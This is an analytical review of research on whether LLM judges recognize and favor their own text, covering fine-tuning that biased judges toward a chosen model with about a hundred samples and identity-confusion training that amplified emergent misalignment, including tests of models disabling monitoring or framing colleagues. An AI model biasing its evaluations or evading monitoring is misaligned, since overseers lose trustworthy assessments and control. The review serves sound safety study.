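In practice, judges often have to do something other than choose between two texts, so St. Amand and colleagues used their fine-tuned models as judges on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 varied instructions. For each instruction, a judge ranked the other models' answers together with the one its own original version had written before fine-tuning. They measured self-preference by how far, on average, the training moved the judge's own answers up the ranking.

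The largest shifts came from training on pairs of quoted chatbot responses, the training most like the judging task. GPT-OSS raised its own answers by an average of 0.76 places and Qwen by 0.45. A shift of 0.76 is equivalent to moving its own answer up one place on about three instructions in four. After training on single quoted texts, the shifts were 0.14 for GPT-OSS and 0.37 for Qwen. Training with the texts presented as the model's own earlier turns, or on other kinds of task, had weaker and less consistent effects.

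Llama moved its own answers down the ranking in five of its seven versions. St. Amand and colleagues suggest that this may be noise, or that Llama, the smallest of the three models, had trouble applying a two-way decision to a ranking. The second explanation fits Llama's large gains on the preference questions, where it only had to give a digit. It also implies that a model whose self-preference rises on pairs may not favor its own text more when it judges in some other way.

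Favoritism did not rise consistently with recognition across the three models. Qwen improved the most at recognizing its text in unfamiliar formats, so it should have shifted furthest in the ranking if better recognition increased favoritism by a fixed amount. GPT-OSS shifted further than Qwen despite improving very little in unfamiliar formats. This comparison is slightly flawed because the GPT-OSS version that shifted by 0.76 was trained on quoted pairs, while the gain of 0.02 on quoted pairs comes from versions trained on the other formats. Training on quoted pairs from other tasks did improve GPT-OSS's recognition of its own chatbot responses, by 0.30 on average. Still, three models with three different patterns are not enough to establish a general linear relationship like the one Panickssery and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5.

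### Teaching a model to claim another model's text

Training a model to recognize its own text could make it favor that text for two reasons. The model may favor text that it takes to be its own, or the training may make it more sensitive to style in general, which happens to help its own text. To distinguish between these explanations, St. Amand and colleagues trained models to give false answers about authorship. They taught GPT-OSS 20B to claim text by Qwen 3.0 30B as its own, and taught Qwen to claim text by GPT-OSS 120B, a larger relative of the 20B model. They chose the larger model because Qwen could too easily tell the smaller one's text from its own.

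If a model's preference follows its belief about authorship, the model should come to favor text it has learned to claim as its own. Both GPT-OSS and Qwen did so after training on quoted pairs of chatbot responses. In the AlpacaEval ranking, GPT-OSS raised Qwen's answers by 1.14 places, and Qwen raised GPT-OSS 120B's answers by 0.33 places.

The same change appeared on the direct preference questions, mainly for GPT-OSS. It became more likely to choose Qwen's text as the better of two, by 0.52, and its score on single texts rose by 0.36. For Qwen the changes were 0.08 and zero, so its results only weakly support the claim that preference can be redirected.

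The false claims also carried over to some tasks outside the training. On pairs of answers to sensitive questions, Qwen's rate of claiming GPT-OSS 120B's text rose by 0.95, which means it went from at most 5% to at least 95%. GPT-OSS 120B refuses to answer most of these questions, so its text is easy to spot, and Qwen may have needed only to learn to claim the refusals. But on code, Qwen claimed the other model's text slightly less often than before.

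This experiment makes it unlikely that the AlpacaEval shifts came only from the model getting better at recognizing style. It also shows that a model can come to favor text it didn't write. GPT-OSS gave Qwen's answers a larger boost after learning to claim them than it gave its own answers after learning to recognize them. However, the boost may not depend on the model claiming the text as its own. A model that practices selecting Qwen's text as the right answer might come to rate that text highly even if the question were about something else. Neither team trained a model to identify another model's text under that model's real name and then checked whether the trained model came to prefer that text.

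The practical risk to benchmarks is the same either way. Training on about a hundred samples was enough to bias a judge toward a model the trainer chose. St. Amand and colleagues point out that anyone who can fine-tune a model could do this. They suggest that models might also pick up such a bias by accident if their post-training includes similar tasks, but they have not shown that this happens.

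### Whether the training makes judges less accurate

A judge that ranks its own answers higher after training isn't necessarily a worse judge, because it may have underrated them before. St. Amand and colleagues measured only the change in rank, not whether the new rankings were more or less accurate. The GPT-3.5 results are more worrying because the trained model's preference for its own text went far beyond what human raters would support, but those ratings covered 300 pairs of summaries, none written by people. Neither experiment shows how much harmful self-preference the training adds.

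The starting level of self-preference is also in dispute. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in four reproduced studies to judges' uncertainty. Comparing the same judge before and after training avoids part of this problem, but not all of it if the training also makes the judge more certain. Training did make GPT-3.5 more certain, as its preference depended on the order of the summaries in 58% of XSUM pairs before training and 9% after.

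For questions with a right answer, the available evidence comes from judges that were not trained to recognize their own text. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and then judge pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. When the judge's own answer was the wrong one, preferring it correlated strongly with identifying it as its own (r = 0.63, across more than 6,600 judgments). But a judge that repeats its mistake when judging has a reason to do both, since it would rate the wrong answer as correct and also recognize it as the answer it would give. Testing whether authorship training adds to such errors would require training the judges and then giving them the same pairs again.

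## Is recognition the cause of self-preference?

Recognition probably causes some self-preference, but most of the self-preference measured in untrained judges has other explanations. Telling a judge that it wrote a text usually raises the score it gives that text a little. This effect is less certain when the judge works out the authorship itself, because whatever helps it recognize the text, such as familiar wording, might also raise the score for other reasons.

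### Shared habits of answering

The linear relationship that Panickssery and colleagues found between self-recognition and self-preference in GPT-3.5 might only reflect a change in how the model answers any question about two summaries. For example, training made the model more decisive, which would turn a slight lean toward its own summaries into a strong one, both when it is asked which summary it wrote and when it is asked which it prefers.

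Greater confidence can't be the whole explanation, because it would strengthen a lean in either direction. Before training, GPT-3.5 leaned slightly away from its own CNN highlights on both questions. Greater confidence alone should have lowered both scores, but authorship training on CNN articles raised them to almost 1.

A shared rule for choosing is harder to rule out. Training might teach the model to pick summaries with certain features, whatever the question. But the model doesn't apply any such rule identically across questions. After GPT-3.5 learned to pick the longer XSUM summary, its choice depended on the order of the summaries in 60% of pairs when the question was about authorship, but in only 16% when it was about preference. Its average scores were still almost the same, at 0.572 and 0.567, so it may have followed one rule more consistently on one question than on the other.

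Panickssery and colleagues reply that length may be a cue to authorship. But a model could also use length to answer both questions without connecting it to authorship, and its scores would look the same.

They also checked whether training had made the models better writers, which would have justified a stronger preference for their own work, and found that it had not. Excluding the runs that ruined a model's summaries, judges gave the new summaries an average preference score of 0.46 against the old ones, slightly below an even split. This doesn't rule out the quality heuristic, in which a model claims a text as its own because it likes it.

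### Familiar wording

A judge might favor its own text simply because the wording is what it expects. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gives the n successive words or word fragments of a text the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ).

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) traces self-preference to low perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a model, so a model that gives every word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4 on that text. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for it, because it generates words to which it assigns high probability. According to Żatuchin's summary of the result, judges score low-perplexity text higher whoever wrote it.

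Pombal, Rei and Martins tested this explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their twelve judges checked outputs against separate yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a program passes a particular test. The researchers counted how often each judge approved an output that had actually failed, and calculated

ratio = (error rate on the judge's own failures) / (average error rate on unrelated models' failures).

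On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GPT-5's code failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly judged that it had passed 128 of them, or 38%. It made the same error on 1.9% of the tests that unrelated models' code failed. The ratio of these two rates is about 20, by far the highest in the study. A ratio of 1 would mean no self-preference.

Familiarity was controlled for by sorting all the outputs into quarters according to how predictable they were to each of the nine judges with openly available weights. In the most predictable quarter, the ratio was still 1.48 on the programming problems (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61), but it was 1.03 on medical conversations and 0.94 on simple instructions such as avoiding commas. So predictability doesn't seem to explain all the self-preference on code. But the control is rough, because a judge's own outputs rarely fell into the other three quarters and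 may still be the most predictable ones within the top quarter.

The researchers also asked the nine judges whether they had written each output. On the programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own outputs that it recognized and 0.72 for those it didn't. It was 1.01 and 0.78 on the medical conversations, and 1.16 and 1.09 on the simple instructions, where the intervals overlap. The result for code fits the idea that recognition makes judges lenient, but it also fits the quality heuristic. If code looks right to a judge but fails a hidden test, the judge is likely both to approve it and to identify it as its own.

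*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested familiarity another way, by removing the models' own wording. Ten models were given a pool of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, style, character or setting, and asked to choose the 20 most useful for building a story. Each model did this 30 times. Their choices differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which of the ten had made a selection 50.7% of the time. All ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had made each one.

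Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. But some selections were popular with every judge, and some judges were generous to everyone. To separate these effects, the researchers fitted the model

score = β₀ + β·(own selection) + judge + selector + selection,

where the last three terms allow for a judge's generosity, the general quality of a model's selections, and the quality of the particular selection. The coefficient β is the extra score a judge gives its own work. It was 0.18 with all ten judges and 0.003 after the researchers excluded two judges that gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores.

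Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity should have produced self-preference here, since each judge's own selections match its tastes. This is weak evidence against the perplexity explanation because the sentences were the same for every model and the researchers shuffled their order, so a judge's own selections were familiar only in content. The judges also differed widely, which the average doesn't show. When the researchers kept all ten judges and let β vary between them, its standard deviation was 0.41 to 0.63, depending on the quality being scored. Some judges may therefore favor their own selections while others mark them down.

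Even a perfect control for familiarity wouldn't show whether recognition or familiarity causes self-preference. If a model recognizes its own text by how familiar the wording is, then comparing only equally familiar texts removes part of what it uses for recognition. A small remaining preference would then be compatible with both explanations.

### Better answers and shared mistakes

Some judges prefer their own answers because those answers are better. According to Żatuchin, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that on tasks with checkable answers, most of strong judges' self-preference is justified because their answers are right. But being right can't explain harmful self-preference, and Pombal and colleagues note that the same judges also tended to favor their own answers when those were objectively worse.

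When the texts are equally good, the direction of the bias varies between judges. Żatuchin cites a study by Yang and colleagues of 20 judges, in which eight favored their own text on such pairs and nine favored the other text. If recognition generally raised a judge's opinion of a text, far fewer judges should favor the other text, unless those that did were mistaking it for their own.

Other comparisons still find a positive bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, measures how much more a judge prefers a related model's answers than people do, then subtracts the same excess for six unrelated control judges. The result is positive for most judge-model pairs. The human ratings cancel out as long as everyone rates the same pairs of answers. If a judge picks a related model's answer 60% of the time, people 50% and the control judges 55%, the score is (60 − 50) − (55 − 50)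 = 5 points, the difference between the judge and the controls. Most of these judge-model pairs involve a relative of the judge rather than the judge itself, so this bias needn't depend on a judge recognizing its own text.

Strong models' mistakes may also be harder to spot, which could look like leniency when these models judge their own code. Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with models of similar ability on the tests that both models' code had failed. GPT-5's ratio stayed high, at 7.1 against OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. General difficulty therefore can't explain most of GPT-5's leniency toward its own code.

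A shared mistake might explain GPT-5's leniency toward its own code. If GPT-5 misreads a problem both when writing the code and when judging it, it may approve code that solves the wrong problem. Unrelated models can fail the same test for different reasons that GPT-5 would notice. Mahbub and Feng call this kind of agreement shared belief, and they conclude that it replaces recognition as the source of self-preference once a judge can no longer recognize its own style. GPT-OSS 120B's results also fit this explanation. On the programming problems, its ratio was 6.0 for its own code and 9.0 for GPT-5's, so it was more lenient toward a related model than toward itself. That may be partly because GPT-5's failures are harder to spot, but recognition of its own text would not produce this difference.

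### Judges that can't tell which answer is better

To isolate harmful self-preference, researchers look only at cases where the judge's own answer is the worse one. A judge that guesses in these cases will still choose its own answer about half the time, and they count those choices as self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues correct for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's answer with one from another model that did equally badly on the same kind of comparison.

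Let s(a, b) be the probability that the judge gives to answer a being better than answer b, averaged over both orders. The judge's own answer is J, the substitute model's answer is K, and the answer they compete against is R. The corrected self-preference is

average of s(J, R) − average of s(K, R),

counting only cases where J or K is worse than R. A judge that guesses gives both J and K about 50%, so its corrected score is zero. A judge that especially favors its own bad answers has a positive score.

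Llama 3.1 8B is a typical example. On 2,038 AlpacaEval comparisons where its own answer was worse, it gave that answer an average probability of 39.1%. It gave equally bad answers by the substitute models 32.3%, so its corrected self-preference is 6.8 percentage points, a reduction of 82.6%. (A passage in the paper's text gives 49% and 3.2% for this judge, but the breakdown by opponent in the appendix agrees with 39.1% and 6.8%.) The remaining self-preference is statistically significant, but much smaller than the original figure suggests.

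Self-preference fell by an average of 89.6% across 37,448 comparisons. The tables show that this is the amount removed, although its position in the abstract, right after the share of results that remain significant, makes it easy to read as the amount left. Across six tasks, including coding, translation and general knowledge, the average reduction ranges from 68% on questions about truthfulness to 99% on competition mathematics, and the 47 combinations of judge and task average about 88%. On the news summaries, the reductions are 136% to 148%. A reduction exceeds 100% when a judge rates the substitute's bad answers above its own. The 89.6% is therefore an average of percentage changes, and doesn't mean that every judge lost about nine-tenths of its bias.

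Some large models still showed a substantial bias after the correction. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the corrected figure was 23.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 19.3 for Qwen 2.5 72B, down from 65.4% and 62.0%, but these results are based on only 58 and 50 wrong answers. On the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both preferred the substitutes' summaries to their own by about 18 to 23 points. The substitutes were newer models and may have written better summaries.

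Roytburg and colleagues attribute the self-preference that the subtraction removes to the judges' uncertainty. Judges that were uncertain about their own wrong answers were usually uncertain about the substitutes' wrong answers too, with a correlation of 0.85. But the subtraction removes any bias that applies equally to both answers, including a confident mistake that the two models share. It is therefore stronger evidence that authorship matters little than that uncertainty explains the bias it removes.

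The researchers also repeated the analysis using only substitutes that had given the same wrong answer as the judge. This helps control for shared belief, since the judge has the same reason to agree with both answers and only the explanations differ. On average across the mathematics, coding and multiple-choice tests, eight of the eleven judges no longer favored their own answers, but Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 2.5 72B still did, by 8 to 13 points. These three judges preferred their own explanations, perhaps because they recognized them or just because the reasoning was familiar.

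This correction might also remove some of the effect of recognition. G. found that a chat model can be about as confident that it wrote another chat model's summary as that it wrote its own. If a judge favors text it believes it wrote, and it mistakes the substitute's text for its own, it will favor both. The subtraction would then cancel a bias that does come from the judge's beliefs about authorship. Testing whether recognition causes self-preference requires changing who the judge believes wrote the text without changing the text itself.

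### Telling the judge who wrote the text

Panickssery and colleagues (2024) put the source's name after each summary and asked the judge which summary it preferred. They then swapped the names, putting the judge's own name on the other summary. If the label affects the judge's choice, its preference for its own summary should fall after the swap. The table shows that preference, where 0.5 means no preference.

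| Judge and collection | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XSUM | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4, CNN | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2, XSUM | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2, CNN | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 came to prefer whichever summary was labeled as their own. On CNN, the labels had little effect, and GPT-4 still strongly preferred its own highlights when they were labeled with another name. Adding either correct or false labels moved Llama 2 from no preference to a strong preference for its own summaries. It is hard to see why a false label would do that, so there may be an error in the scoring.

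Correct labels added only 0.02 or 0.03 to the GPT models' preferences. The models may have already recognized their own summaries, but this can't explain the result for GPT-3.5, which was near chance at recognizing its own. The names may also have carried reputations, so GPT-3.5 might rate a summary higher because it is labeled "GPT-4" rather than because of any distinction between itself and others. Chae and colleagues cite a later experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the name "Claude" raised scores from several judges and "Gemini" lowered them.

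To avoid this problem, Chae and colleagues used labels without names in a second experiment with their story selections. For each of the ten judges, they found 40 pairs in which the judge had scored its own selection and another model's nearly the same with the sources hidden. The judge then scored each selection separately, once labeled as its own and once as another language model's, so half of the labels were false.

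Selections labeled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on the 7-point scale than those labeled as another model's, and all ten judges showed this difference. The actual source made almost no difference (0.02 points), and the effect of the label was about the same whether the label was true or false. Compared with their earlier scores without labels, six judges both raised the scores of selections labeled as their own and lowered those of selections labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised scores under the "own" label, by 0.28 points, and GPT-5.5 mainly lowered scores under the other label, by 0.34.

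This is the best evidence that authorship can affect a judge's opinion. The same judges saw the same selections with only the label changed, so quality, familiar wording and uncertainty can't explain the difference. Each judge also scored selections one at a time, which rules out a habit of answering "1" or "2".

A replication with research proposals found smaller effects. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, a different model rewrote them in a uniform style, and the judges scored them on 10-point scales. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. A simple tendency to favor one's own work would not lower any score, so the label may instead change what the judge expects of a proposal.

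Telling a judge that it wrote a text is also different from letting it infer this. The judge might treat the label as a hint about what the user wants to hear. If it has to infer authorship instead, it may have only a weak suspicion, which could have less effect than being told. The label experiments therefore show how a judge behaves when told it wrote a text, but not how often or how confidently it infers this in ordinary use, and self-preference there depends on both.

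Knowing who wrote a text doesn't always lead to favoritism, either. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own drafts. A model wrote a draft that broke a simple rule, such as a requirement to use only lowercase letters. The researchers proposed an edit that, according to a checking program, fixed the problem without breaking another rule. They then asked the model that wrote the draft, in the same conversation, whether to accept the edit, and asked a different model the same question in a new conversation. The first model didn't need to recognize its style, because the conversation showed that it had written the draft.

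Across 85 drafts from four mid-range models, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of these good edits and the other models rejected 20.4%. The gap of −5.1 percentage points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7) gives no sign that models defended their own work. Guey and Bougault acknowledge a flaw in the comparison, which is that the outside readers differed greatly in strictness. They rejected between 9% and 44% of the edits depending on whose drafts they were reading, while models judging edits to their own drafts rejected between 14% and 18%. Strict outside readers could hide some resistance by the models that wrote the drafts. The results also don't rule out effects smaller than about 13 points, and the strongest models weren't tested. Asking the same model to judge each edit both as the author and in a new conversation would remove the difference in strictness.

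In an earlier pilot with only 11 drafts, they had used labels and found almost no effect. Two models accepted 44.3% of good edits to drafts labeled as their own and 43.5% to drafts labeled as another model's. Khullar and colleagues likewise found that telling a model it had proposed an action didn't, by itself, make it more lenient about the action's safety. Labels may matter more when a judge is rating something like originality, where no fact contradicts a higher score, than when it can check the work against a rule. That would explain why Chae and colleagues found an effect and the others didn't, but these few studies differ in too many ways to establish it.

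### A control for redirected training

After St. Amand and colleagues trained models to claim another model's text, the models began to rank that text higher, either because they took it to be their own or because they had practiced selecting it as the correct answer. A further training run could separate these explanations. GPT-OSS 20B learned to pick Qwen 3.0 30B's text when asked which of two texts it had written itself. A second copy of GPT-OSS would see the same pairs and learn the same answers, but it would be asked which text Qwen had written. Both copies would get the same practice in picking out Qwen's style, but only the first would learn to call that text its own.

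If both copies moved Qwen's answers up the AlpacaEval ranking by about the same amount, practice in selecting the text would be enough to explain the result, and the model's claim to have written it would add nothing. If the first copy moved them up more, the difference would show how much the claim contributes.

Neither St. Amand and colleagues nor Panickssery and colleagues include this control. A model that learns which text in a pair is Qwen's also learns, by elimination, which one is its own. That could raise its preference for its own text and hide an increase in its preference for Qwen's. Pairing Qwen's text with a third model's, in both versions of the training, would avoid this problem. The judge might also associate the name "Qwen" with good or bad writing, so it would help to repeat the experiment with several models, including some weaker than the judge. Having the judge score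 each text separately after training would show whether its preferences also change when it isn't choosing between two texts.

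## What happens when training lowers self-recognition?

Training that lowers self-recognition seems to worsen misbehavior in models fine-tuned on bad examples. No experiment has shown convincingly whether it also makes a model favor its own text less when acting as a judge. Most of the evidence comes from Tagade, Zhou and colleagues' *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. For instance, a model fine-tuned only on insecure code may start to endorse harmful ideologies or give manipulative advice in conversations unrelated to code.

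### Authorship questions with random answers

Tagade and colleagues worked with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B and ByteDance's Seed-OSS 36B, all from 2025 or earlier. To induce misbehavior, they fine-tuned Qwen and Seed on unpopular aesthetic preferences, risky financial advice or bad medical advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the aesthetic preferences or on insecure code, because OpenAI's service rejected the financial and medical data as harmful.

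Before or after this bad training, the researchers also trained the models on 2,000 authorship questions. In each, the model was given an XSUM article and two summaries, one by the model and one by Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, and had to say which it had written. Recognition training paired these questions with the correct answers, while identity-confusion training paired them with "1" or "2" chosen at random.

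Training on random answers doesn't reward a model for telling the two texts apart. If the model gives probability p to the digit of its own summary, its expected loss is −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p), which is 1.20 at p = 0.9 and reaches its minimum of 0.69 at p = 0.5. The training therefore pushes the model toward an even split on every pair, but the model could reach that split without losing its ability to recognize its own text. Redirected training, in which St. Amand and colleagues taught models to claim another model's text, differs because the model still has to tell the texts apart.

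The researchers measured misbehavior in four ways. They calculated the share of wrong answers on a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about matters that people often get wrong. They also asked eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues' original study of emergent misalignment. GPT-4o scored the replies, and a reply counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30% for alignment and above 50% for coherence. The other two tests describe situations in which the model might disable its monitoring system or frame a colleague to gain more power over a company's resources. Neither test gives the model tools, so they measure its willingness to act, not its ability. The overall figure is the unweighted average of the four measures.

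### Bad training lowers recognition by itself

The idea of confusing models on purpose came from an unexpected result. After the models were trained on bad data, none of which concerned authorship, self-recognition fell to about chance in seven of the eight combinations of model and data. The exception was Seed trained on unpopular aesthetic preferences. The test used summaries that the models had written after this training, so they didn't have to recognize the writing of an earlier version of themselves.

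GPT-4.1's summaries hardly changed after it was trained on unpopular preferences. For example, its summaries of an article about the actor Daniel Radcliffe's 18th birthday were much the same before and after training, and both mentioned his taste for books, CDs and DVDs. The researchers judged this similarity by eye and did not measure it. If they are right, the training did not change the model's style but disrupted its ability to recognize its own text. One way to check would be to train a different model to identify GPT-4.1's summaries, then test whether it can still identify the ones GPT-4.1 writes after training on unpopular preferences.

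The models' descriptions of themselves changed much more. The researchers asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times and grouped similar answers. The original models' answers fell into one or two groups. Most of the badly trained models gave a much wider range of answers and often failed to name themselves or their developer. GPT-4.1, after learning unpopular preferences, once replied that it loved Minions in tuxedos. But GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still named itself correctly even though its self-recognition fell, so knowing its own name evidently doesn't enable a model to pick out its own summary.

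Tagade and colleagues conclude that bad training destabilizes the model's normal character rather than replacing it with a coherent bad one. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found more consistent behavior in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They trained the same Qwen model on six kinds of bad data. For each of 350 prompts, they showed the model its own reply beside an artificial alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. After training on risky financial advice, Qwen chose its own reply 99% of the time when that reply was harmful, but no more often than chance when it was harmless. After training on insecure code, it chose 97% of its harmless replies and 14% of its harmful ones.

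A model like this can score near 50% without guessing. If half of its replies were harmful, the version trained on insecure code would score (97 + 14)/2 = 55.5%, even though it follows a strong rule about which replies to claim. Such a model has little basis for choosing between two news summaries, because neither is likely to be harmful. The chance-level scores may therefore mean that bad training changed which texts a model treats as typical of itself. G. found that Llama disowned the summaries it had written as a pirate, which suggests the same thing.

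The two studies needn't contradict each other, since a model could describe itself in dozens of ways and still consistently claim harmful replies as its own. Misaligned models also still describe themselves accurately in some ways. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models rate themselves as more harmful after becoming misaligned, and that this change reverses when further training restores their behavior.

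### Confusing the models on purpose

If losing track of authorship contributes to misbehavior, training a model to be more confused about authorship should make it misbehave more. In most cases, Qwen and Seed models that went through both identity-confusion training and bad training were more misaligned than those that went through bad training alone. The order of the two made little difference.

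This shows that identity-confusion training can amplify the effects of bad training, but not that it makes a well-behaved model dangerous. A developer would want to know whether it does before using the training to keep a monitor from recognizing its copies. In early runs with GPT-4.1, identity-confusion training alone produced only a little misalignment, less than bad training alone or the two combined.

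It is also unclear whether the question about authorship matters. Training on random answers might do harm whatever the question, for example by teaching the model that its answers needn't depend on what it has read. Tagade and colleagues didn't train the same models on random answers to a question unrelated to the self, such as which summary contains more vowels, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations. If that training made Qwen and Seed misbehave just as much, confusion about identity wouldn't be needed to explain the result.

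The researchers could not measure the GPT-4.1 models that went through both trainings with matching system prompts, because OpenAI's safety checks rejected them. (A system prompt is a set of instructions that comes before the user's first message.) They took the rejection as a sign of extreme misalignment. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests every fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harmful content, including hate, self-harm and instructions for illegal acts, and blocks the model if too many of the tested examples in a category fail.

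The rejection is some evidence, because GPT-4.1 models with only the bad training had passed the same kind of check. But a rejection doesn't show how badly a model failed. None of the check's 13 categories concerns truthfulness or resistance to monitoring, so the rejected models might not have scored especially badly on the researchers' own measures. OpenAI tells users which categories a model failed, and that list would be more informative than the rejection alone.

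The checks may also be erratic. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 mini had failed the checks, although the same data and settings had once produced a model that passed. A reply said that OpenAI had made an update to prevent this. A researcher on another project, who was unsure of the details, recalled that a GPT-4.1 model had failed a check after training on randomized authorship answers, apparently without any bad data. If the researcher remembers correctly, either random answers do more harm on their own than they appeared to in the early runs, or the checks sometimes reject harmless models.

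Repeating the experiment would help, but little time remains to do so on GPT-4.1. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service. It has closed the service to new users and will let existing users start training jobs only for the coming months.

### Recognition training as a cure and as a protection

Tagade and colleagues also did the opposite, giving models the authorship questions with correct answers. They compared this with training on 2,000 examples of correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general-knowledge questions.

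Recognition training reduced misalignment after the bad training, but so did the other three kinds of further training. Training on unpopular preferences had raised GPT-4.1's average misalignment from 0.03 to 0.49, and all four brought it back down to between 0.05 and 0.08. After recognition training, GPT-4.1's error rate on TruthfulQA was 25%, compared with 12% to 15% after the others. Those errors alone add about 0.06 to the average of four scores, so the other three scores must have been close to zero. In Qwen, recognition training was the least effective of the four. In Seed, it worked better than training on general-knowledge questions for all three kinds of bad data, but training on correct advice generally worked better still.

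The researchers suspect that further training reverses misbehavior when it restores an ability that the bad training had damaged. To test this, they taught Qwen to count the words in summaries. Training on unpopular preferences had made Qwen much worse at counting words, training on risky financial advice had made it slightly worse, and training on bad medical advice had made it better. Practice at counting reduced the misbehavior caused by the preferences and the financial advice, but not the misbehavior caused by the medical advice.

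That pattern fits the explanation, but it rests on only three cases, and the financial-advice model improved more than you would expect from its slight loss of counting ability. If the explanation is right, recognition training works as a cure because recognition is one of several abilities that bad training damages. Recognition wouldn't need any special connection to good behavior.

Weckauff and colleagues tried using other kinds of training about the self to undo the effects of bad training on Qwen. Harmful answers became less common after training on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious, and fell to a similar degree after training on 600 in which it denies being conscious. Both sets present the assistant as an AI system reflecting on its own nature, which may reinforce its usual character. Another 600 examples, in which the assistant claims to be self-aware, did not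 have the same effect, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

The case for recognition training is stronger when it comes before the bad training, as a protection. In GPT-4.1, it was the only training that improved all four measures. Training on correct financial and medical advice made the model less likely to disrupt monitoring but increased its errors on TruthfulQA, while training on general-knowledge questions made it more likely to disrupt monitoring but reduced those errors. In Qwen, training on correct advice first worsened the misalignment that risky financial advice later caused. Recognition training never made misalignment substantially worse, and it gave the lowest average misalignment in four of the six pairings of a model (Qwen or Seed) with a type of bad data.

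The researchers conclude that recognition training strengthens the model's character. A simpler explanation is possible for GPT-4.1, because its summaries were consistently longer than Claude 2.1's. It could have answered the authorship questions by picking the longer summary, without recognizing its own. Qwen and Seed provide a better test. In an early version of the work, the researchers trained both models to pick the longer of two summaries, using the same format and number of examples as in the recognition training, and this had almost no effect on their misalignment. So in those two models, practice in comparing summaries doesn't seem to be enough to change misalignment much, and it may matter what the question is about.

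### Truthfulness, coherence and system prompts

That early version relied mainly on TruthfulQA to measure misalignment. Readers objected that a wrong answer on TruthfulQA can come from ignorance as easily as from a willingness to deceive. Bad training might also make a model less coherent, which would lower its score without making it more harmful.

The later version deals with much of this by adding the other three measures, one of which excludes incoherent replies. Errors on TruthfulQA alone also can't explain the average for GPT-4.1. Even if the badly trained model had answered every TruthfulQA question wrongly, its other three scores would have to average 0.32 for the overall figure to reach 0.49. The later version also added comparisons with training on correct advice and general knowledge, which showed that recognition training has no special advantage as a cure.

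Doubts about system prompts are harder to settle. By default, Qwen's software adds a system prompt saying that the model is Qwen and that Alibaba Cloud created it. When the researchers removed this prompt during training on bad data but kept it during testing, misalignment fell for all three kinds of bad data, and by more than half for risky financial advice.

The researchers took this to mean that bad training works through the model's sense of its own identity (functionally, a consistent character). But any text that appears in both training and testing might link the two, regardless of its content. To show that identity matters, they would need to compare Qwen's system prompt with others of similar length, including some with a false name for the model and some with no mention of identity. One reader also found that a smaller Qwen model still became misaligned after training with an empty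 system prompt. The researchers have since moved their experiment to an appendix.

How well recognition training protects a model also depends on the system prompts. In the early experiments, the authorship questions came with a system prompt about comparing summaries, while the bad training used Qwen's default prompt or none. When the researchers made the prompts match, recognition training protected GPT-4.1 and Qwen less well. If it worked by strengthening the model's usual character, it should have worked at least as well under the model's usual prompt. The researchers suggested that the mismatched prompt had led the model to associate the bad behavior with the summary-comparing role rather than its ordinary one. If so, some of the protection came from the difference between the prompts and would disappear if a developer used the same prompt throughout.

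### Whether self-preference falls too

Tagade and colleagues measured recognition and misbehavior but not self-preference, so their results can't show whether a model that fails to identify its own text also stops favoring it. Mahbub and Feng measured self-preference after lowering recognition, but they lowered it by altering the text, not the judge.

The closest experiment to the missing one is a control in an older study by Panickssery and colleagues, who trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to answer with random digits. They don't report which question the models were trained to answer this way, so it may not have been about authorship. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 on both questions only because it kept repeating one digit.

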